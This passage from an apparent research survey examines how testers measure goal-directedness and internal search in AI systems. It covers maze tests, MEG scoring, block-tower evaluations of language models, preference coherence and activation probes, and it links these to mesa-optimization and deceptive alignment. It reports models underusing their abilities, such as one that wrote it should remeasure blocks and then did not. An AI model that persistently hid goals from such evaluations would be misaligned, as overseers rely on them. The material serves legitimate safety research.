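An overall improvement with more thinking time is weak evidence of search. If 90% of searching systems and 75% of comparable heuristic systems improve, seeing an improvement raises the probability of search from 50% to only about 55%. Larger gains on harder problems are somewhat better evidence, but the dead-end filler also shows them, because the harder mazes it solves are also larger.

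The tester should therefore vary two things independently, the number of options worth comparing and the distance information has to travel. One maze might have a single long corridor with long false branches, and another several complete routes of different quality. A dead-end filler does better with more time on the first maze but never chooses between the routes in the second.

The test is even more revealing if extra time makes a system abandon an adequate option for a better one. Suppose a maze has a muddy route of four steps, each with a penalty of 3, and a dry route of eight steps, each with a penalty of 1. The total penalty is 12 for the muddy route and 8 for the dry one. A value-iteration agent that starts with no known routes and passes penalties back from the exit one square per round will find the muddy route after four rounds. After eight rounds, it will find the dry route and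 switch to it. If the tester shortens the dry route to six steps, the switch should come two rounds earlier. If the tester instead keeps all eight dry steps but raises the penalty to 2 each, the dry route's total is 16 and the agent should keep choosing the muddy route.

Neither a rule that fills in dead ends nor activations that take time to settle would produce these changes. A network could still imitate them with rules for familiar mazes, so the test mazes should combine costs and lengths in ways that were absent from training. The tester should run the same mazes on the value-iteration agent, a dead-end filler, and a single-pass network with as many layers as the recurrent network has iterations. For a language model, the controls should include meaningless text as long as the reasoning, and copies of the reasoning with the comparison between options removed.

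## Scoring goal-directedness from behaviour alone

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Assuming that a strong chess program wants to win, for example, is a much more practical way to predict its moves than working through its code. Attributing a goal to a falling stone doesn't help, because Newton's laws predict its path better than a desire to reach the ground would. Several researchers have used this idea to score goal-directedness. They record a system's behaviour, find the goal that predicts it best, and compare that prediction with one that uses no goal.

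### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a "device". A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names a goal and predicts the actions that serve it. If the two start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

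Here *M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, assign to the recorded actions, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is the same for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on paths through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. In their device descriptions, each move depended only on the last move and the kind of square ahead. That still allows 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 280 trillion, sets of rules.

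| Path | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to one |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to one |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to one |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to one |

Whether a path is judged to be an agent's or a device's depends on which descriptions the tester allows. For example, one path headed for one balloon and then turned back for another. It was judged to be an agent's path when the agent descriptions could include a change of goal. If they had allowed only one fixed goal, a device description would have explained the path better.

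The device descriptions also left out the system's position, so they could not include rules such as "at this junction, go north". Adding such rules might not have changed the verdicts. A table with a separate entry for every square, and no prior reason to favour one entry over another, predicts the first move from each square no better than chance. The goal description would therefore predict a direct path to a balloon better than the table would, even if such a table had produced the path.

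Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. They point out that AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without tree search, reacting only to the current position. They still think "it wants to win" describes the network much more simply than a long list of weights does. They use "agent" to mean a system that a goal describes well, whether or not it optimizes internally.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

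In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The tester starts with a utility function *U*, which assigns each outcome a number according to how well it meets a supposed goal. For each achievable average utility, the tester finds the most random policy that achieves it, using entropy to measure randomness. This choice avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.

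These policies form the maximum entropy policy set, Π<sub>*U*</sub>. The score is the accuracy with which the best of them predicts the system's actions, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(D_t \mid S_t) - \log \frac{1}{|D_t|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, π is the system's policy, *D<sub>t</sub>* is its decision at step *t*, *S<sub>t</sub>* is the situation it observes, and |*D<sub>t</sub>*| is the number of options it has. The logarithm of an action's predicted probability is 0 when that probability is 1, and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

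Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse knows which end and moves one way or the other. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The maximum entropy policies then all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(\text{towards the cheese}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

The rationality parameter *β* sets how reliably the policy pursues the goal. At zero the policy is random, and below zero it avoids the cheese.

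If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has *β* = log 2, which gives that move a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gets log ½, or −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Best *β* | Average log probability | MEG |
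|---|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Never | −∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because both results are unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that a tester who doesn't want this can make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

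When a task has several steps, the value of an action depends on what the system will do next. The calculation therefore works backwards from the last step:

$$Q_t(s,d) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{d'} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(s',d')}\right]$$

Here *s'* is the situation that follows, and at the last step only the first term remains. The predicted probability of each action is proportional to *e*<sup>*βQ*</sup>. With a known utility function, the tester proceeds as follows:

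1. Choose a starting value for *β*.
2. Calculate *Q* for every situation and action, and turn it into a policy.
3. Compare the average utility of this policy with that of the system.
4. Raise *β* if the system does better, lower it if the system does worse, and return to step 2 until the averages match.
5. Calculate how much better than chance the final policy predicts the system's actions.

Predictive accuracy has no false peaks as *β* varies, so this procedure approaches the true score. If the goal is unknown, the tester looks for the utility function that gives the highest score. A neural network can represent the utility function, and step 4 then adjusts the network's weights as well as *β*. This raises the utility of situations that the system visits more often than the model policy does, and lowers the utility of those it visits less often. The search can get stuck at a false peak,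 so the result is only a lower bound on the true score. Both versions require running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough.

### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. First, multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that values cheese at 2 instead of 1 gets the same score, because a smaller *β* compensates.

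Second, the score is 0 for a completely random policy and cannot exceed the sum of log |*D<sub>t</sub>*| over all decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the single best or single worst policy for the goal. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 13.9 for ten choices among four options, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable.

Third, a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot influence.

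They also prove that if actions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome, provided any utility function over each outcome is allowed. A tester can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the distant outcome, but cannot use the score to tell a final goal from a step towards it.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and 30% of the time the wind carries the agent one square further up than its action would take it. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere.

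In the first experiment, MacDermott and colleagues mixed random actions into good policies. With 10% random actions, the goal-directedness score was 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. With 50%, the scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9, and with 80% both were close to zero.

The second experiment used optimal policies but made the goal easier by adding squares to it.

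| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, since more policies succeed at it. The last column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its behaviour better. The score can therefore favour a goal other than the one the policy was optimal for. In the first row, the search also did not find the highest score, since a utility function equal to the true reward would have scored 37.8.

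Another weakness is that a system whose goal is intact could lose most of its score through occasional random actions. In the experiments, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward, but the policy with 10% random actions scored only 2.4. This is probably because the model assigns a low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while random actions are as common beside the cliff as elsewhere.

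### Policies for sparse and dense rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask what kind of process would likely produce a given policy. One process picks a policy at random. Another assigns random rewards to every situation and finds a nearly optimal policy for those rewards. A third does the same with sparse rewards, which are close to zero in all but a few situations. Policies for sparse rewards should be more far-sighted, because the agent may have to take many steps before it gets a significant reward.

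The score *G* is the ratio of a policy's probability under a more goal-directed process to its probability under a less goal-directed one. Calculating it directly would require going through every possible reward function. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies from the two processes and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the more goal-directed process, then

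$$G = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.8, for example, gives a score of 4.

The first experiments used 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten situations and four actions. The best clue that a policy was optimal for some reward was how rarely it stayed put, and the second best was how many other situations it could reach. In these worlds, the classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

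A more complex classifier did make that distinction in a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera then used classifiers of this type to compare two kinds of policy whose origins they knew. One kind looked up the best action in a learned table of values, and the other came from 1,000 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search guided by those tables. The classifiers rated both kinds about the same, but with less confidence for the search policies.

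This would be direct evidence that the measure cannot detect search if the classifiers had not failed a more basic check. Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each table policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings hardly changed. The classifiers seem to have learned mainly how often a policy stays in place, and Xu and Rivera call these results inconclusive.

They also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some versions received feedback on every token and others on one random token per text. A classifier that read the models' activations correctly ordered models trained on a second dataset, placing those that received feedback on ten tokens per text between the two extremes. On average, the error on a random token is the same as the error over the whole text, so the two kinds of training differ in how noisy the feedback is. The result is therefore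 little evidence about goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave any common trace inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a separate classifier could identify a network's task from its weights no better than chance. This does not refute Xu and Rivera's result, because they used activations and did not try to identify particular goals.

### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

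Rajcic and Søgaard also constructed cases in which behavioural scores seem to fail. If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse that wanders at random pursues cheese as well as any mouse could. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, by the third property. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. The objection is correct but matters little if the score is treated as a measure of evidence for goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, because no behaviour in a grid without cheese could reveal whether the mouse wants cheese.

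A stone that "craves" cheese is easier to handle. It has only one option, and log 1 is 0.

The third case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy achieves the same average utility, so the most random policy is the only one in the set and the score is again 0. But a tester who also records the direction of travel could propose the goal "enter from the left", and a mouse that always goes left would score 0.69. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how the tester models the situation.

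MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge an extreme version of this problem. If the utility function may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. Scoring a language model by the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. The tester should decide in advance which outcomes count and exclude the system's own actions. A system may also score low because it lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) propose a correction for ability in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*.

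The hardest objection is that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. More tests can separate some of these goals, such as offering the mouse a choice between cheddar and bread. But testers can separate only the goals they have thought of, and CliffWorld shows that the best-scoring goal may be too narrow.

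The formula also treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A tester can hold one mouse's policy fixed and score the other, but this leaves out how they would adapt to each other.

### A planner and a table with the same score

MEG uses only the environment, the utility function and the system's policy, which is a more serious limit for anyone looking for search. Suppose one mouse predicts where each move would take it, compares the results and picks the move that leads to the cheese. Another has a table with two entries, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right". Both always reach the cheese and score 0.69.

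The same construction works for any task with a finite number of situations. The tester runs a planner in every situation, records the probability of each action in a table, and gives the table to a second system that only looks up entries. For CliffWorld, the table has at most 40 rows, one per square, if the policy depends only on position. A table copied from an optimal planner would score 37.8, the same as the planner. No choice of utility function could separate them, because the formula receives the same policy in both cases. The methods of Orseau and colleagues and of Xu and Rivera have the same limit whenever they use only behaviour.

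The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1 for two systems with the same policy, so the score is no evidence of which one is an optimizer. Planners and heuristic systems often do have different policies, so a high score could still favour one over the other. But training has usually already made the network reliable at its task, and a high score then mostly reflects that reliability. If 95% of successful optimizers and 90% of successful heuristic systems score highly, a high score raises the probability of an optimizer from 50% to 51%.

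### One goal across changed environments

A goal-directedness score is more useful when a single goal has to explain behaviour in several environments. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing how actions affect the world could separate true goals from ones that merely fit particular conditions, but they leave this extension of MEG to future work.

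For example, suppose a switch can reverse the mouse's corridor, so that a step to the left carries the mouse to the right, and a light tells the mouse which setting is on. The planning mouse understands the light and gets the cheese in both settings, but the mouse with the two-entry table gets it only in the normal setting. If the tester scores each setting separately, the table gets 0.69 in both, because always missing the cheese counts as much as always finding it. The tester should instead fit one utility function and one *β* to both settings together. Across the two settings, the table finds the cheese half the time, so its best *β* is 0 and its score falls to 0. The planner still averages 0.69 per decision.

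A table with four entries, one for each combination of light and cheese, would pass this version too. The tester can make such tables impractical by using many environments. A 4-by-10 grid has 66 places for a wall between neighbouring squares, which allows 2<sup>66</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup>, layouts. No table could cover them all, but a compact rule such as filling in dead ends might handle them.

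Changing the environment can also narrow down an agent's goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or also place a smaller value on a square *y* that lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, it values *y* too.

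Amin and Singh prove that a tester who can freely change the effects of actions can recover an agent's rewards to any chosen precision, apart from their scale and zero point. The tester first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations to find the best and the worst. The agent then chooses between staying in a third situation and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and the tester works out how much it values the third from the odds at which it switches. Many comparisons fit into one experiment, so with 100 situations, about 21 experiments would give every value to within 1% of the range. The tester can never rule out that the agent values everything equally and its choices reflect no preference.

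The proof assumes that the agent already chooses optimally for some reward, so it cannot establish that the agent is an optimizer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists further requirements, including that the agent observes everything relevant and generalizes perfectly to each new environment. If a mouse wrongly believes that a passage is blocked, its detour may look like a preference for the longer route. Bellot and colleagues raised the same difficulty with their medical AI. A tester should therefore check what the agent knows about each change before inferring a new goal.

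With these precautions, the score can help to interpret a test in unfamiliar situations. In the maze whose exit has moved, the tester could fit a utility function on half of the new layouts and score it on the other half, to guard against goals that fit only by chance. Like the formal measure that Langosco and colleagues used, this would distinguish an agent that heads for the old corner from one that is lost. It would not distinguish an agent that searches for the corner from one that follows a rule leading there.

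## Scoring language models: separating effort from ability

Suppose a tester asks two language models to build the tallest tower they can from two of four blocks, and both towers come out too short. One model is bad at measuring blocks, while the other is good at it but measures each block only once before building. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't account for ability, so it makes no allowance for this difference. Success at a task mostly shows what a model can do, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that consistent failure may likewise reflect limited ability. A tester therefore has to estimate how well a model could have done before judging how fully it pursues a goal.

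### The share of its ability that a model uses

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it with a ratio:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each *R* is an average return over many attempts at the task, such as the average height of the finished towers. *R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average return, and *R*<sub>random</sub> is that of a policy that acts at random. *R*<sub>best</sub> is the highest average return that any policy could achieve with the model's level of the abilities the task requires.

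A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would show that the tester had underestimated the model's abilities. A model can do a task badly and still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a correction of this kind could in theory deal with their cheese-craving stone. But under this formula the stone's score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

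### Block towers

Everitt and colleagues ran their main experiments with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. When the model wasn't given the heights, it could measure each block any number of times. The readings varied randomly around the true height, with a standard deviation of 10%, and the researchers told the model in the instructions that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. They set four main tasks and separately tested the abilities each one required.

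| Task | Goal | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Work out the same division and build it | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
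| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. The environment's replies also had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Nobody can observe directly what a model would achieve by using its abilities fully, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which averages many random trials. For the information-gathering task, it works as follows:

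1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's attempts at the task.
2. For each block, draw an error at random from those the model made when estimating a height was its only task, and add it to the true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Record the combined height of two blocks picked at random, for comparison.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

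Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 9 and 10 cm tall. In one trial, the errors might make the 7 cm block seem 8.2 cm tall and the 9 cm block 8.0 cm, with the other two estimates nearly right. The simulated model would then stack the 10 cm and 7 cm blocks, for a height of 17 cm instead of the possible 19 cm.

Two blocks picked at random from this set have an average combined height of 16 cm. Suppose the simulation gives an average of 18.6 cm for a model that measures well, but its actual towers average only 17.3 cm. Its score is

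$$\frac{17.3 - 16}{18.6 - 16} = \frac{1.3}{2.6} = 0.5$$

A second model also builds towers that average 17.3 cm, but it measures badly. The simulation gives the same height for this model, which gives it a score of 1. Both models reach 91% of the greatest possible height, so a measure of raw success would rank them equally.

### Results for the models of spring 2025

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. They seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was too small to be sure of.

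The most common failing was measuring too little. On average, every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built poor towers without taking any more.

The scores differed from raw performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly because they built about as well on it as they had in a separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect on the building test but did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task, so they scored lower.

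The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model and not just of the task. But all four tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers call for tests on hundreds of tasks in many fields.

Everitt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, the model's towers were far shorter than the simulation predicted they would be if it fully used its abilities.

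Two other tests measured persistence without estimating ability. In the falling-tower test, the model had to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a certain height. The model could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more.

The other test counted how many times a model measured a block when estimating its height was the only task. Each extra measurement improves the estimate less than the one before, so continuing to measure suggests a stronger pursuit of accuracy. The results again roughly matched the main scores. But Everitt and colleagues point out that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so this test cannot show whether a model that measures a block 20 times is deliberately seeking a precise answer or repeating its earlier actions out of habit.

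Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer models, so the scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Such results can go out of date quickly. In goal-drift experiments by Menon and colleagues, the 2025 models tested barely drifted under pressure that had affected earlier models.

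### Full use of ability without search

A model could score 1 by following the rule "measure each block five times, then stack the two with the highest averages". It would not need to compare plans or predict what another measurement would add. An optimizer could score well below 1 if its objective also included finishing quickly. If 60% of optimizers and 50% of heuristic systems scored close to 1, such a score would raise the probability of an optimizer from 50% to only 55%.

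A low score fits a bundle of heuristics well, because a rule for careful measurement might be triggered by questions about height but not by requests to build a tower. The score could also have simpler causes, such as a model becoming less accurate over a long exchange. Everitt and colleagues tested this by taking the Gemini models through the separate steps within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the main cause.

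The method also assumes that models try hard in the separate tests. A model that measured each block only once in every setting would appear to have little ability and to use all of it, which would give it a score of 1. A tester can't pay models for accuracy, but could try several prompts in the separate tests and use the best result as the estimate of ability.

Looking at which blocks a model measures may reveal more. In a published run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, then measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each. One of the new readings for the second-tallest block, 7.08 cm, was lower than the only reading for the third, 8.15 cm. A system that worked out the value of each measurement would probably have measured the third block again. The model never did, though it still built the right tower. Its choices fit the rule "remeasure the blocks that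 seem tallest", but a single run is only an illustration. A proper test would vary the gap between the second and third blocks over many runs and record which blocks the model remeasures.

### Consistent preferences

Another possible sign of a single objective is coherence, meaning that a system's choices don't contradict one another. If a model prefers a parrot to a mug and a mug to a pen, but a pen to a parrot, no ranking of the three can explain its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for such contradictions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models saw two at a time and had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which they preferred.

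The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order. They then fitted a utility function that gives every outcome *x* an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*², which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is Φ(*z*), where

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

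Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root in the denominator gives 84%. By default, the method uses about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, against 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the parrot, the mug and the pen. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

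Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that these models have value systems and increasingly use them to make decisions.

Critics doubt that the fitted numbers describe stable values. The original study inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. The model favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair when that option was available.

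Another critic reran the released code and got a rate of about six American lives to one Japanese life. When the options also stated who would die, the rate fell to 1.7 to one. The study's first author replied that the new wording described different situations, but agreed that the models have no single utility function.

These objections count more against the particular values than against coherence. Indifference between countries is also a coherent preference, and GPT-4o's other choices might still fit a ranking. But coherence is weak evidence of internal optimization, because simple rules can produce it. Suppose a model adds points for words such as "cure" and subtracts them for words such as "war", then picks the option with more points. Its preferences can never form a cycle. The model does compare two options by a score, but the question supplied both options and required a choice.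 The model may do nothing similar when it writes code or plans a journey.

The open-ended questions come closer to testing this, since the model has to think of the options itself. But fame could explain the results, because a model might rate a much-discussed painting highly and also name it first, without using the rating to choose. A tester could check this by training the model to rate an obscure painting highly and seeing whether its open-ended answers change too.

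Incoherent preferences would be some evidence against a single fixed objective, but a badly worded question could also cause them. An optimizer that interpreted the same question differently at different times would seem to have no stable objective.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* looks for coherence in a model's mistakes. The name comes from a theory of Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who suggested that more intelligent systems might behave less coherently, as people often do, instead of single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving models the same question many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

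$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the target, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, but its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 1. Both have the same total error. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula for probabilities.

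The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Errors became more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions also take more reasoning, so they split each question's answers into a longer half and a shorter half. Errors were more incoherent in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

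Length may still not cause the incoherence. Some wrong answers might need a long argument to look plausible, and longer attempts would then have more ways to go wrong, whichever model wrote them. Raising the reasoning budget also made errors slightly less incoherent for every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size had no consistent effect on how coherent the errors were. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers describe the relationship as inconsistent and the result on reasoning length as their most robust finding.

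In a further experiment, the researchers trained transformers to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer started at a random point on a bowl-shaped surface and took steps of fixed length towards the bottom. Larger transformers reduced their bias faster than their variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. They compare this to training a mesa-optimizer, but the task does not require one. The surface was the same throughout, with its lowest point at *b* and its shape given by a matrix *A*, so the right step from any point *x* is

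$$u = -\eta\,\frac{A(x-b)}{\lVert A(x-b) \rVert}$$

where *η* is the length of the step. A network can calculate this with one fixed formula and never compare two candidate steps. Repeating the step lowers the error, as an optimizer would, but the network that produces each step may be a heuristic system.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. A model that almost never errs can score close to 1 if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. In reply, the research team accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended simple, measurable definitions and expects them to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments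 do. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes.

Neither a high nor a low value shows whether a model is an optimizer or a bundle of heuristics. An optimizer with the wrong objective would make consistent errors, but so would a faulty lookup table. An optimizer that compared only a few randomly chosen candidates would make inconsistent errors, as would a set of rules sensitive to small differences in wording.

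The result also depends on what the tester counts as an answer. Suppose a maze agent takes a different route every time but always ends up in the empty corner where the exit used to be. The agent would look incoherent if the tester scored its routes, but scoring its destinations would reveal a consistent goal. A tester should therefore score the outcomes that a suspected goal concerns, and check whether errors that look different lead to the same outcome.

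### Goals in the prompt and goals in the weights

The block-tower experiments measure only how fully a model pursues a goal given in its prompt, and that goal disappears when the tester deletes the prompt. The model might search for ways to achieve the goal, which would make it an internal optimizer while the prompt is present. But deceptive alignment requires an objective that persists across updates to the model's weights, and a high score for building towers is not evidence that the model has one.

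A goal learned in training could lower a model's score on a goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that seems to put little effort into building towers might be using all its ability to keep its answers short. The tester could separate these explanations by letting the model request ten measurements with one short command. If it then measures thoroughly, the length of the exchange probably held it back before, although a learned habit of writing short answers would produce the same result.

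The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured are more likely to be stored in the weights, because no prompt told the models what to value. The researchers also changed such preferences by training Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so the training affected more than the questions it included. However, the model's open-ended answers matched its highest-rated option only 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after, so even preferences stored in the weights may have little influence on what a model does.

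## Reading goals, plans and values from a network's activations

Two maze agents can take the same route while storing different information. One might store the exit's position and its own next ten steps, while the other stores only the direction of its next step. A tester with access to the activations can look for this difference directly by training a probe to read the information, then changing that information to see how the agent's behavior responds.

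### Training and checking a probe

Suppose the tester suspects that a maze agent represents the position of the exit. A careful test has six steps:

1. Choose the variable, and the layer and moment at which the network should hold it.
2. Run the network on many mazes, record its activations, and label each record with the exit's true position.
3. Train a probe on some of the mazes and measure its accuracy on the others.
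4. Train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, on the raw picture of the maze, and on arbitrary labels.
5. Use the simplest probe that works.
6. Change the information in the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where *h* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are learned in training, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. The first two comparisons in step 4 have been used before. Jenner and colleagues used an untrained copy of the network as a baseline for their chess probe, and Bush and colleagues used the raw board as a baseline for their Sokoban probes.

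Training a probe on arbitrary labels shows how much it can memorize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, recommends reporting a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on arbitrary ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 80% and 30% has a selectivity of 50 points, so it is better evidence despite its lower accuracy on the real labels. The survey also cites a finding that a complex enough mapping can make a network with random weights appear to carry out an algorithm the researcher chose.

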